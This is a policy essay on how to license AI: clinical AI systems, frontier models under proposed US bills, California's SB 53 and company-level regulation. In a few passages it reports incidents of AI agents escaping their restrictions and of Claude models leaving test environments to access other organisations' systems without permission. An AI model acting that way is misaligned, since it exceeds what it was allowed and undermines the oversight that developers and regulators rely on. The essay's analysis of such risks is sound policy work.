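The developer would apply to license its base model. The AI would first take the equivalent of national board exams in the tasks it was meant to perform. It would then work under supervision in accredited health systems, much like a doctor in residency. The licence would specify which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each year the developer would rerun the tests and report how the AI had performed with patients. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, has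 published the article's table of the main steps.

Each hospital would still decide whether to use the AI and for what, within the limits of the licence. It could switch the AI off locally if the results fell below its standards. A licensing board would handle complaints and could put the AI on probation, require a correction, or suspend or revoke the licence. A public database would list disciplined models. For high-risk work or work under a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm. For lower-risk work that the AI did more independently, liability would move to the developer.

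Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a narrower unit of licensing in JAMA in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would need to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three stages of the US medical licensing exam. It would then work there under supervision, and its licence would cover a defined set of tasks "in that setting". The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

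Bergman's reason is that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". He cites a sepsis-prediction program whose maker's favourable reports did not guarantee that it would work on a particular hospital's patients. The drawback is the number of reviews required. If 400 clinics each had to supervise 250 cases, they would need 100,000 reviews, and the clinics with the fewest doctors would have the most trouble providing them. Clinics with the same configuration and similar patients could perhaps pool their reviews.

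Some state proposals would license the service itself. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would create a new class of AI healthcare provider that must carry malpractice insurance. Its successor, the institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would set up a board of technologists and clinicians to govern such services. The board would need a two-thirds vote to pass any rule restricting what the AI could do or who could enter the market, so a minority could block new limits even after something had gone wrong.

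### When one hospital's copy makes a mistake

A doctor who moves to another hospital is still the same person, so their old record is some evidence of how they will practise there. A clinical AI's record is harder to assign because it may reflect one version of the model, one configuration, or the patients and equipment at one hospital.

Suppose 40 hospitals use the same licensed AI, and at one of them it recommends twice the safe dose of a blood thinner. How widely to suspend the AI depends on where the fault lies.

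| Possible cause | What to suspend |
|---|---|
| The hospital's records system sends the AI an out-of-date body weight | Dosing at that hospital, until it repairs the link |
| The latest version, installed at 25 hospitals, misreads a new kind of lab report | That version at all 25, which could go back to the previous one |
| Every version handles patients with failing kidneys badly | Dosing for those patients at all 40 |

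None of these faults is an obvious reason to suspend everything the AI does everywhere. If it also reads X-rays, it could continue to do so unless the investigation cast doubt on those readings too.

To find the cause, investigators could give the same patient's record to copies at other hospitals and compare the recommended doses, a test that is impossible with doctors. They would need to repeat it because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the other copies made the mistake 20% of the time, investigators would need 14 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the mistake appeared only at the first hospital, they could change the settings there one at a time until it stopped.

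The tests might take a day, and patients need protection in the meantime. The first hospital could immediately stop using the AI for dosing, and the board could order doctors at the other 39 to check every blood-thinner dose. Suspending the whole licence immediately would be safer at a hospital with enough doctors to take over, but it might leave patients at Bergman's rural clinic with nobody to treat them.

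Under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, the hospital could switch off its copy without waiting for the board. But the other hospitals would need to know, in case their copies had the same fault. The public database should therefore include local shutdowns, with the model version and configuration, as well as formal discipline by the board.

Updates make the record even harder to interpret. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that a generative model can change daily, so an annual test could leave months of changes unexamined. The board could follow the FDA's method and let a new version keep the licence only if it passed tests agreed in advance. A clean record under the old version is weak evidence about a retrained one, but a complaint should stay open until the developer shows that it has corrected the fault. Otherwise a company could clear its disciplinary record by releasing a new version.

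### Objections and replies

The first difficulty is legal. Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman replies that Doctronic's system is a medical device under FDA guidance. The Utah agreement leaves federal law in force, since a state can waive only its own laws. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but it could change its position.

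ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, another model bill, would have states recognise autonomous clinical AI as a professional service instead of a federally regulated device, but that label would not bind the FDA. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, is more promising. It would let an AI system prescribe a drug if the state had authorised the system to do so and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The FDA could then review the product for the whole country while each state decided what work to allow. As of April 2026 the bill had not left committee.

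Some people with experience of device regulation also doubt that it suits generative AI. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports that Bakul Patel, who formerly led the FDA's digital health work, and David Blumenthal of Harvard called existing device rules "ill equipped" for it. They favour oversight modelled on the training and certification of clinicians. Patel now works for Google, which has an interest in how regulators treat such tools.

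Medical bodies object to the AI working alone. The Utah board argues that every refill requires clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or may need a different dose. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for continued physician oversight. Utah's AI office replies that refill decisions made without the AI are often no better informed. Pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and busy clinics approve many renewals with little individual review. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and patients who can't renew a prescription may stop taking their medicine.

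The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Pharmacists may know the patient, and a full medical history matters most in chronic illness. Officials say the list leaves out drugs that need routine lab tests, yet it includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which they treat kidney tests as relevant in their own memo. This weakens the case for fully automatic renewal of everything on the list, but a blanket ban would also stop renewals of allergy tablets and vitamin D.

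*JAMA* has also published a more sweeping reply, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which the investment firm Khosla Ventures hosts on its website. The reply rejects the assumption that doctors assisted by AI will always provide the best care. If AI alone becomes better, compulsory human review could make some decisions worse. Doctronic's results can't settle this because they measure agreement with doctors, not patient outcomes.

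Advocates of licensing disagree about exams. Bergman would require high scores on the doctors' exam, while Bressman thinks such exams are no longer meaningful for AI. A model can answer the questions well and still invent facts or give in to a patient who insists on the wrong drug. Supervised work with real patients is better evidence if the reviewers are independent and there are enough cases to reveal rare mistakes.

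In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside Bressman and colleagues' article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) question whether medical boards could acquire the expertise to judge AI. They also expect that some central body will still have to assess a model's potential for harm before anyone uses it. The FDA could do this under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, which keeps the agency's role before release and gives continuing oversight to the boards.

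The editorial also calls liability a "thorny question". Making developers liable for the AI's more independent work is straightforward when the model is at fault. In the blood-thinner example, however, the hospital may have sent the wrong patient weight to a model that worked properly. A fair rule would need to let the developer recover the cost from the hospital, and both would need records of what data the AI received.

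## Bills in the US Congress to approve frontier models

The proposals for medical AI would license a system for particular tasks. Some members of the US Congress want the federal government to examine frontier models before anyone decides what tasks they will do. Their proposals range from full licensing to compulsory tests without a pass-or-fail result.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI. That September, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a short framework for such licensing. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A company would have to register information about its models, test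 them before release, manage their risks and report incidents.

The framework combined several units of licensing. The company would hold the licence and the review would focus mainly on the model, but a risky use could also bring a model within the rules. The framework was a set of principles rather than a bill, and it left open how sophisticated a model had to be to need a licence and whether an update would need a new one.

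### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal returned with a narrower bill in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would cover any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The department could replace this threshold by rule, but only with Congress's approval, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

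A developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over the model's code, weights, training data and other details on request. It could not "deploy" an advanced model until it complied. Deploying means giving anyone outside the company access to the model, including by publishing the weights. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

Testers with the skills of sophisticated attackers would try to get past the model's safeguards, and the developer would receive a report on the risks they found. But the bill sets no standard that the model must meet and gives the department no power to refuse a release because of the results. If a model helped the testers to design a weapon, a developer that had cooperated fully could still release it without breaking this law. The bill therefore requires testing but does not create a licence in Guha and colleagues' sense.

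The bar on deployment also depends on the developer's overall conduct. Nobody may deploy an advanced system unless "that person is in compliance" with the duty to take part. Read literally, this rule would stop a developer that withheld one model's weights from deploying any of its other advanced models, even those the testers had already examined.

The bill barely addresses updates. Anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system counts as a developer, so a company that heavily retrained somebody else's model might have to join the programme. The bill doesn't define "substantially" or require new tests for each version.

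S. 2938 could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including certification and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no further action as of June 2026.

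### A pause followed by federal approval

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something much closer to a full licence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on developing other advanced AI, and a new federal agency to review models once the pause ends. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the July 2026 escape of OpenAI agents from their restrictions as one reason for the bill.

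The pause would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that figure in under three days. The pause would start immediately and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The charter would license the company and the final approval would license the model, much as the FAA approves both an airline and the aircraft it flies.

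Under the sponsors' summary, the agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", but the summary doesn't specify which updates would need another review. Developers often correct faults by retraining, and the summary makes no exception for this during the pause, so a strict reading could leave a known fault uncorrected until the department was ready.

The ban on superintelligence depends on what a model can do, which a developer can't be sure of until it has trained the model, whereas it can calculate the number of operations before training begins. The ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models outperform most people at many tasks, and the summary doesn't say how many would count as a broad range. The bill would also ban systems with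 certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people or to change their own functions.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar problem with proposals to pause AI that improves itself. Developers already use coding agents to improve the software that trains the next model, and it is unclear whether a pause would cover this.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, means dissolving the company. That would be a strong deterrent, but it might also remove the organisation best able to repair its models or shut them down safely.

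Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach".

### A power to block releases

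*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were negotiating with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. The government could block the release of those it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

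Developers would also have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Under one option, the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

If the regulator has not examined a model, the developer can release it under a veto but not under a licence. An agency with too few testers would therefore delay safe models if it issued licences, and let some dangerous ones through if it had only a veto. When Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that the negotiations were stuck, the senators had published no text and had not settled how strong the power should be or who would run the safety tests.

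Eight days later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles of her own. They include mandatory safety standards, accountability for developers and continuous independent testing, as Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. Continuous testing would deal with updates better than a single test before release, because testers could compare each version with the last. But the framework is not a bill. A regulator would also need to know what action it could take when a model failed a test.

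In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Congress to require that models be independently examined before developers use them internally, as well as before release (ARI, 2026). A developer can give a new model access to the company's code and computers months before releasing it, and a licence that covers only release would leave that period unregulated.

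### Audits, reports and emergency orders

In the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June. On 23 July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of that draft. Neither the draft nor the bill would require a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model.

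Both texts cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, the rules would then cover it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a new or substantially modified model, covering the model's abilities, intended uses and assessed risks. Larger developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" to assess continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. (These tiers depend on a company's revenue and spending, a way of regulating developers that has its own supporters.)

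The FRONTIER Act would license only these verification organisations. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the organisation had spotted the problem and recommended a suitable correction that the developer failed to make. This gives the organisation a reason to be strict, but its income still comes from the company it assesses. Lorica compares private testing firms to credit rating agencies, which gave high grades to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while taking fees from the banks that sold them. The bill would require verification organisations to disclose their funding and government auditors to report every year on the organisations' independence.

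The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change in how the developer deploys the model that is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing the model's weights. Sun and colleagues' definition of a model would not count releasing the weights as a change, since the weights stay the same. The Act is right to count it, because releasing the weights changes who can use the model and whether anyone can stop them. The developer would initially decide whether a change is substantial, under criteria that the Commerce Department would have to set within 180 days.

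The bill does contain one power similar to suspending a licence. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could order a developer to stop or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. In California, by contrast, Cruise had to show that it deserved its permit back.

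The emergency power is also narrow. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: provide weapons help that isn't publicly available, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A model that gave the pharmacy's customers dangerous advice about drug interactions would not meet this definition, however many people it harmed.

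The Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally capable models with a fifth of the computing power, a model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations would take 4 × 10^25 and fall outside the bill. The limit in Sanders and Casar's bill would still cover it.

The June draft focused on reports, audits and whistleblower protection, and had no comparable section on emergency orders. It would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists no later action.

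None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it regulates | Point of control | Updated versions | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Sophisticated models or high-risk uses | Companies and their models | Before release | No rule | Principles from 2023 |
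| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer's right to release models | Release | Covers those who "substantially modify" a model | Senate committee |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 operations, or superintelligence | Companies and models | Training and release | No rule in the sponsors' summary | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Most advanced capabilities | Models | Release | Not public | Talks stalled |
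| Cantwell framework | Frontier AI | Models and developers | Continuous testing | Continuous testing | Principles only |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developers, and single models in an emergency | Reports at release; orders also cover training and internal use | New report after a substantial modification | House committees |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developers | Reports at release | New report after a substantial modification | Discussion draft |

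Only the 2023 framework and the Sanders–Casar bill are clearly licensing proposals, because they would require a developer to get permission before release. S. 2938 would make release conditional on taking part in tests, and the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would create a veto. The two House texts rely on audits and reports, and the FRONTIER Act adds emergency orders.

### Voluntary review before release

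Federal evaluators already examine some models by agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The June 2026 executive order that Koonin described set up a broader voluntary scheme.

By late July the White House was close to finishing the details of its review framework, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. Hess reported that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models would count as frontier models, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. A company that sells to the government, or fears stricter laws, may not feel free to refuse a review.

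A voluntary review examines the model, as a model licence would, and can find a fault before the public is exposed to it. But it grants no approval that the government could later suspend, and a developer that dislikes the results can release the model anyway or stop taking part. Developers may, however, share more with evaluators who can't use the information against them. The Great American AI Act would have put this protection into law by barring governments from using information a company gave the Center to regulate the activity that the information concerned. Evaluators might then learn of a serious danger that regulators could not act on without evidence from another source.

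### Why a regulator might start with the model

A model learns its most dangerous abilities in training, so if it can help a novice make a biological weapon, the danger exists in every copy. A pharmacy that uses a copy to answer questions about medicines, or a freight broker that uses one to book lorries, has no reason to test for that ability and probably lacks the secret information and specialist staff needed to do so safely.

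Examiners can test a model for some dangers without knowing what it will be used for, which partly answers Guha and colleagues' objection that testing requires knowing a model's purpose. They can't judge how well it would serve a pharmacy, but they can check whether it gives useful help with making a nerve agent, because no acceptable use requires that help. Most of the bills concentrate on dangers of this kind. Their tests could still miss abilities that appear only when someone gives the model better tools or trains it further, so a model that passed could still be unsafe in a later deployment.

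Few organisations train frontier models. Stan reports that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the Senate draft would cover. If five developers each released four such models a year, and 10,000 businesses built a product on each model, licensing models would require 20 reviews and licensing deployments would require 200,000.

A review before release also comes before most of the copying, while the developer has the weights on its own computers, perhaps in a handful of places, and one decision can keep them there. A review before internal use would come earlier still. Lorica thinks requiring developers to evaluate a model before using it to build its successor is practical in principle, but he doubts that their own assessments would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make developers release a model publicly for three to nine months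 before using it for internal research. Ordinary customer use wouldn't reveal what the model might do with access to the company's research tools and training systems.

### The argument for regulating use instead

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, argues that lawmakers should concentrate on what people do with AI. It makes three objections to licensing models: nobody can recall released weights, developers can avoid the rules by working offshore, and US courts may treat publishing a model as protected speech.

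Regulating use works well for the pharmacy. A health regulator could require the pharmacy to test its answers about medicines, whichever model it used and wherever the developer was based. If the pharmacy gave dangerous advice, the regulator could stop that service without interrupting the broker's deliveries. Lorica also prefers applying existing laws to AI within each industry, but asks how anyone would distinguish a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. A health regulator that could examine only the pharmacy might punish it for a fault in the model that the pharmacy could not find or correct.

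Rules on use are weaker against people who intend to break them. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon won't apply for a licence, and the police may not learn of the attempt until afterwards. Such rules also don't cover harm that a model causes inside the developer's own systems before it has customers, unless internal research counts as a use.

The offshore objection is strongest when a foreign developer publishes weights for anyone to download. A foreign company that sells access to Americans has customers, payments and perhaps local offices that the government can reach. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both apply to interstate or foreign commerce, so moving a service's computers abroad would not automatically exempt it. A developer might still choose to serve only other countries, leaving Americans without a model available elsewhere.

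The speech objection has some support in earlier cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But the following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Weights are harder to classify. Researchers publish them to share their work, but nobody can read billions of numbers as they might read source code, and most people download weights to run them.

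American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films and required any such system to provide prompt court review and put the burden of proof on the censor. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have similar protections. The secretary must justify them, they expire, and they can be appealed to a court. A law that kept weights unpublished until an agency finished a review with no deadline would be easier to challenge.

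Regulators can oversee both models and their uses. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but would let them keep regulating the companies and people who use AI. The federal government could then look for catastrophic dangers in a model while a state checked, for example, the advice a pharmacy gives with it.

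### Revoking a hosted model and an open-weight model

The objection that nobody can recall a model is true only of open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for others to download and run themselves. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and customers send it requests, so the developer can recall it.

Suppose the pharmacy uses the hosted version of a model, while the broker has downloaded the same model's weights to its own computers. If the regulator revokes the model's approval, the developer can block new requests within minutes, which stops all 1,000 of the pharmacy's copies. If the developer has kept an earlier approved version ready, it can switch the pharmacy to that. The broker's 2,000 copies keep running. To stop them, the regulator must know that the broker has the weights and have the legal power to order it to stop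 using them.

If the model is hosted, the regulator could also issue narrower orders, such as requiring the developer to refuse questions about drug doses, remove access to payments or cut off one customer. The developer could apply the limits to everyone and show the regulator records of blocked requests. Such an order would have little effect on the broker, which can edit its own instructions and remove any filters that came with the model.

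A developer that loses approval for a hosted model still has the weights and could keep using them for research, unless the order also covered internal use, as an order under the FRONTIER Act could. Somebody could also steal the weights. A stolen model would present much the same problem as an open-weight one, so the review should cover security even if the developer never plans to publish the weights.

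Revoking approval still has some effect on open-weight models. The developer can take down its download page, and the government can order American websites and cloud companies to stop offering the model. Most established businesses would probably comply, if only because their insurers and customers would object to an unapproved model. Europe's power to withdraw models from its market has the same limits once people have their own copies.

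How much a deletion order helps depends on the danger. Suppose 10,000 organisations have downloaded a model and 95% delete it when told to. If the model gives bad medical advice and the organisations have similar numbers of patients, the order removes about 95% of the harm. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, one copy is enough to give an attacker that help, and any of the remaining 500 organisations could pass theirs on.

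For dangers of the second kind, the regulator's last good chance to act is before the weights become public. S. 2938 counts open release as deployment, and the FRONTIER Act would require a new report when a developer publishes the weights of a model it had previously only hosted. A licensing law could require separate approval for that step. Examiners would need to test the weights without the developer's filters and after trying to train away the model's refusals, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. A model might be approved as a hosted service, which can be monitored and shut down, but not for open release.

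## Regulating the developer as a company

A bill that requires approval for models has to define a model and decide when an updated one counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators could avoid much of this trouble by focusing frontier AI law on the large companies that develop the models, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Some rules on models and uses could remain, but the company would be the main target.

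They leave open what the law should require of those companies. The duties could be as light as publishing safety information or as heavy as the rules for nuclear power plants, which need a licence for each site and face continuous inspection. Entity-based regulation therefore isn't necessarily licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer to a company licence. Under its proposal, only developers that submitted to oversight could train risky frontier systems, and those that refused would not be allowed to accumulate the advanced chips needed to do so.

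Ball and Ramakrishnan also think rules on use can be more burdensome than their supporters expect. In early 2025 Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

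### A threshold based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing power.

Some proponents of regulating the developer as a company would set the threshold by spending rather than training compute, because compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by working longer on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost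 certainly fell below the bill's threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also cites initial training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong.

Counting the operations is difficult too. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include those used to generate artificial training data or to restart a run that failed halfway. Developers could also arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Measuring spending has similar problems, because a company whose engineers work on both research and products has some freedom to choose what it calls research.

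A law could instead apply to any model that showed dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

The sample wording would also let a company leave the scheme while its models were still in use. Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion in 2026, then $300 million in each of the next two years. It would be covered in 2026 and 2027 but not in 2028, even if millions of people were still using the model it trained in 2026. A legislature could close this gap by keeping the duties in force as long as the company offers or stores the model.

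### Risks that arise across a company

A regulator that examined only the model before granting a licence would miss dangers that come from the developer itself. A developer might fail to protect a new training method, letting a hostile government steal it and build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such problems.

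Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. A model's faults could also spread if the developer used it to train a successor or to monitor the company's security.

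Events in 2026 support the concern about what happens inside companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. But a model licence that covered testing and internal use could have applied to these tests too, so the incidents don't show that the company must be the unit of licensing.

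Regulating the company makes updates easier to handle. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer might report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm. These duties would apply whether the developer called the result a new model or an update. Someone would still have to judge which decisions were major, but that question is more directly about risk than the question of when an updated model counts as a new one.

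### Banks and drug makers

The paper's main comparison is with finance and insurance, where many American rules depend on the size and conduct of the company. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory doesn't normally become more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so regulators can sensibly approve each drug.

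The comparison with banks is strongest for developers that host their own models, because they can change a model's weights, filters or security at any time. An open-weight model is more like a pill, since the developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### How SB 53 combines models and companies

California enacted SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses different units for different purposes.

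| Part of the law | What it applies to | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a frontier model | A model | More than 10^26 training operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning |
| Definition of a large frontier developer | A company and its affiliates | A frontier developer, with combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Safety framework | A large developer | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
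| Transparency report | A new or substantially modified model | Publish it by the time of release |
| Internal-use summary | A large developer's use of its own models | Send it to the state, normally every three months |
| Incident report | An incident involving a frontier model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The framework must cover much of what concerns Ball and Ramakrishnan, including the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and the risks of internal use. The company writes the framework and decides how large a modification must be to need another transparency report. The state's Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty if the company breaks its own framework, so vague promises are safer for the company than precise ones.

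Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and made the internal-use summaries confidential.

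SB 53 doesn't create a licence. Nobody has to approve the framework or the model, and the penalty clause gives the state no power to suspend the company or its products.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a company must also report certain kinds of deception that show a greatly increased catastrophic risk. A developer whose model broke into another company's computers during a test without injuring anyone would often have nothing to report. European law has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

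### The White House Accord

Exactly a year after SB 53 became law, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The Accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
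- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

These duties fall on companies, although the controls concern models. The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and that minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

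The auditors have no set date to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract months before anyone examined its controls.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

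Naming six companies avoids arguments about thresholds, but a developer that catches up with them later will have made no promises unless somebody persuades it to sign.

### A small firm with a dangerous model

Suppose a start-up with 30 employees spends $5 million training a chemistry assistant, which turns out to give good instructions for making a nerve agent. The firm falls far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. California's SB 53 doesn't cover it either, because the training used 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the law's threshold.

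Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have "any very good answer" to this weakness. If only a few smaller firms could build such models, separate rules might cover them. If many people could, governments might consider restricting who may possess or use the models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They also maintain that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose dangers that cheaper ones did not.

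In SB 53, California's legislators similarly acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

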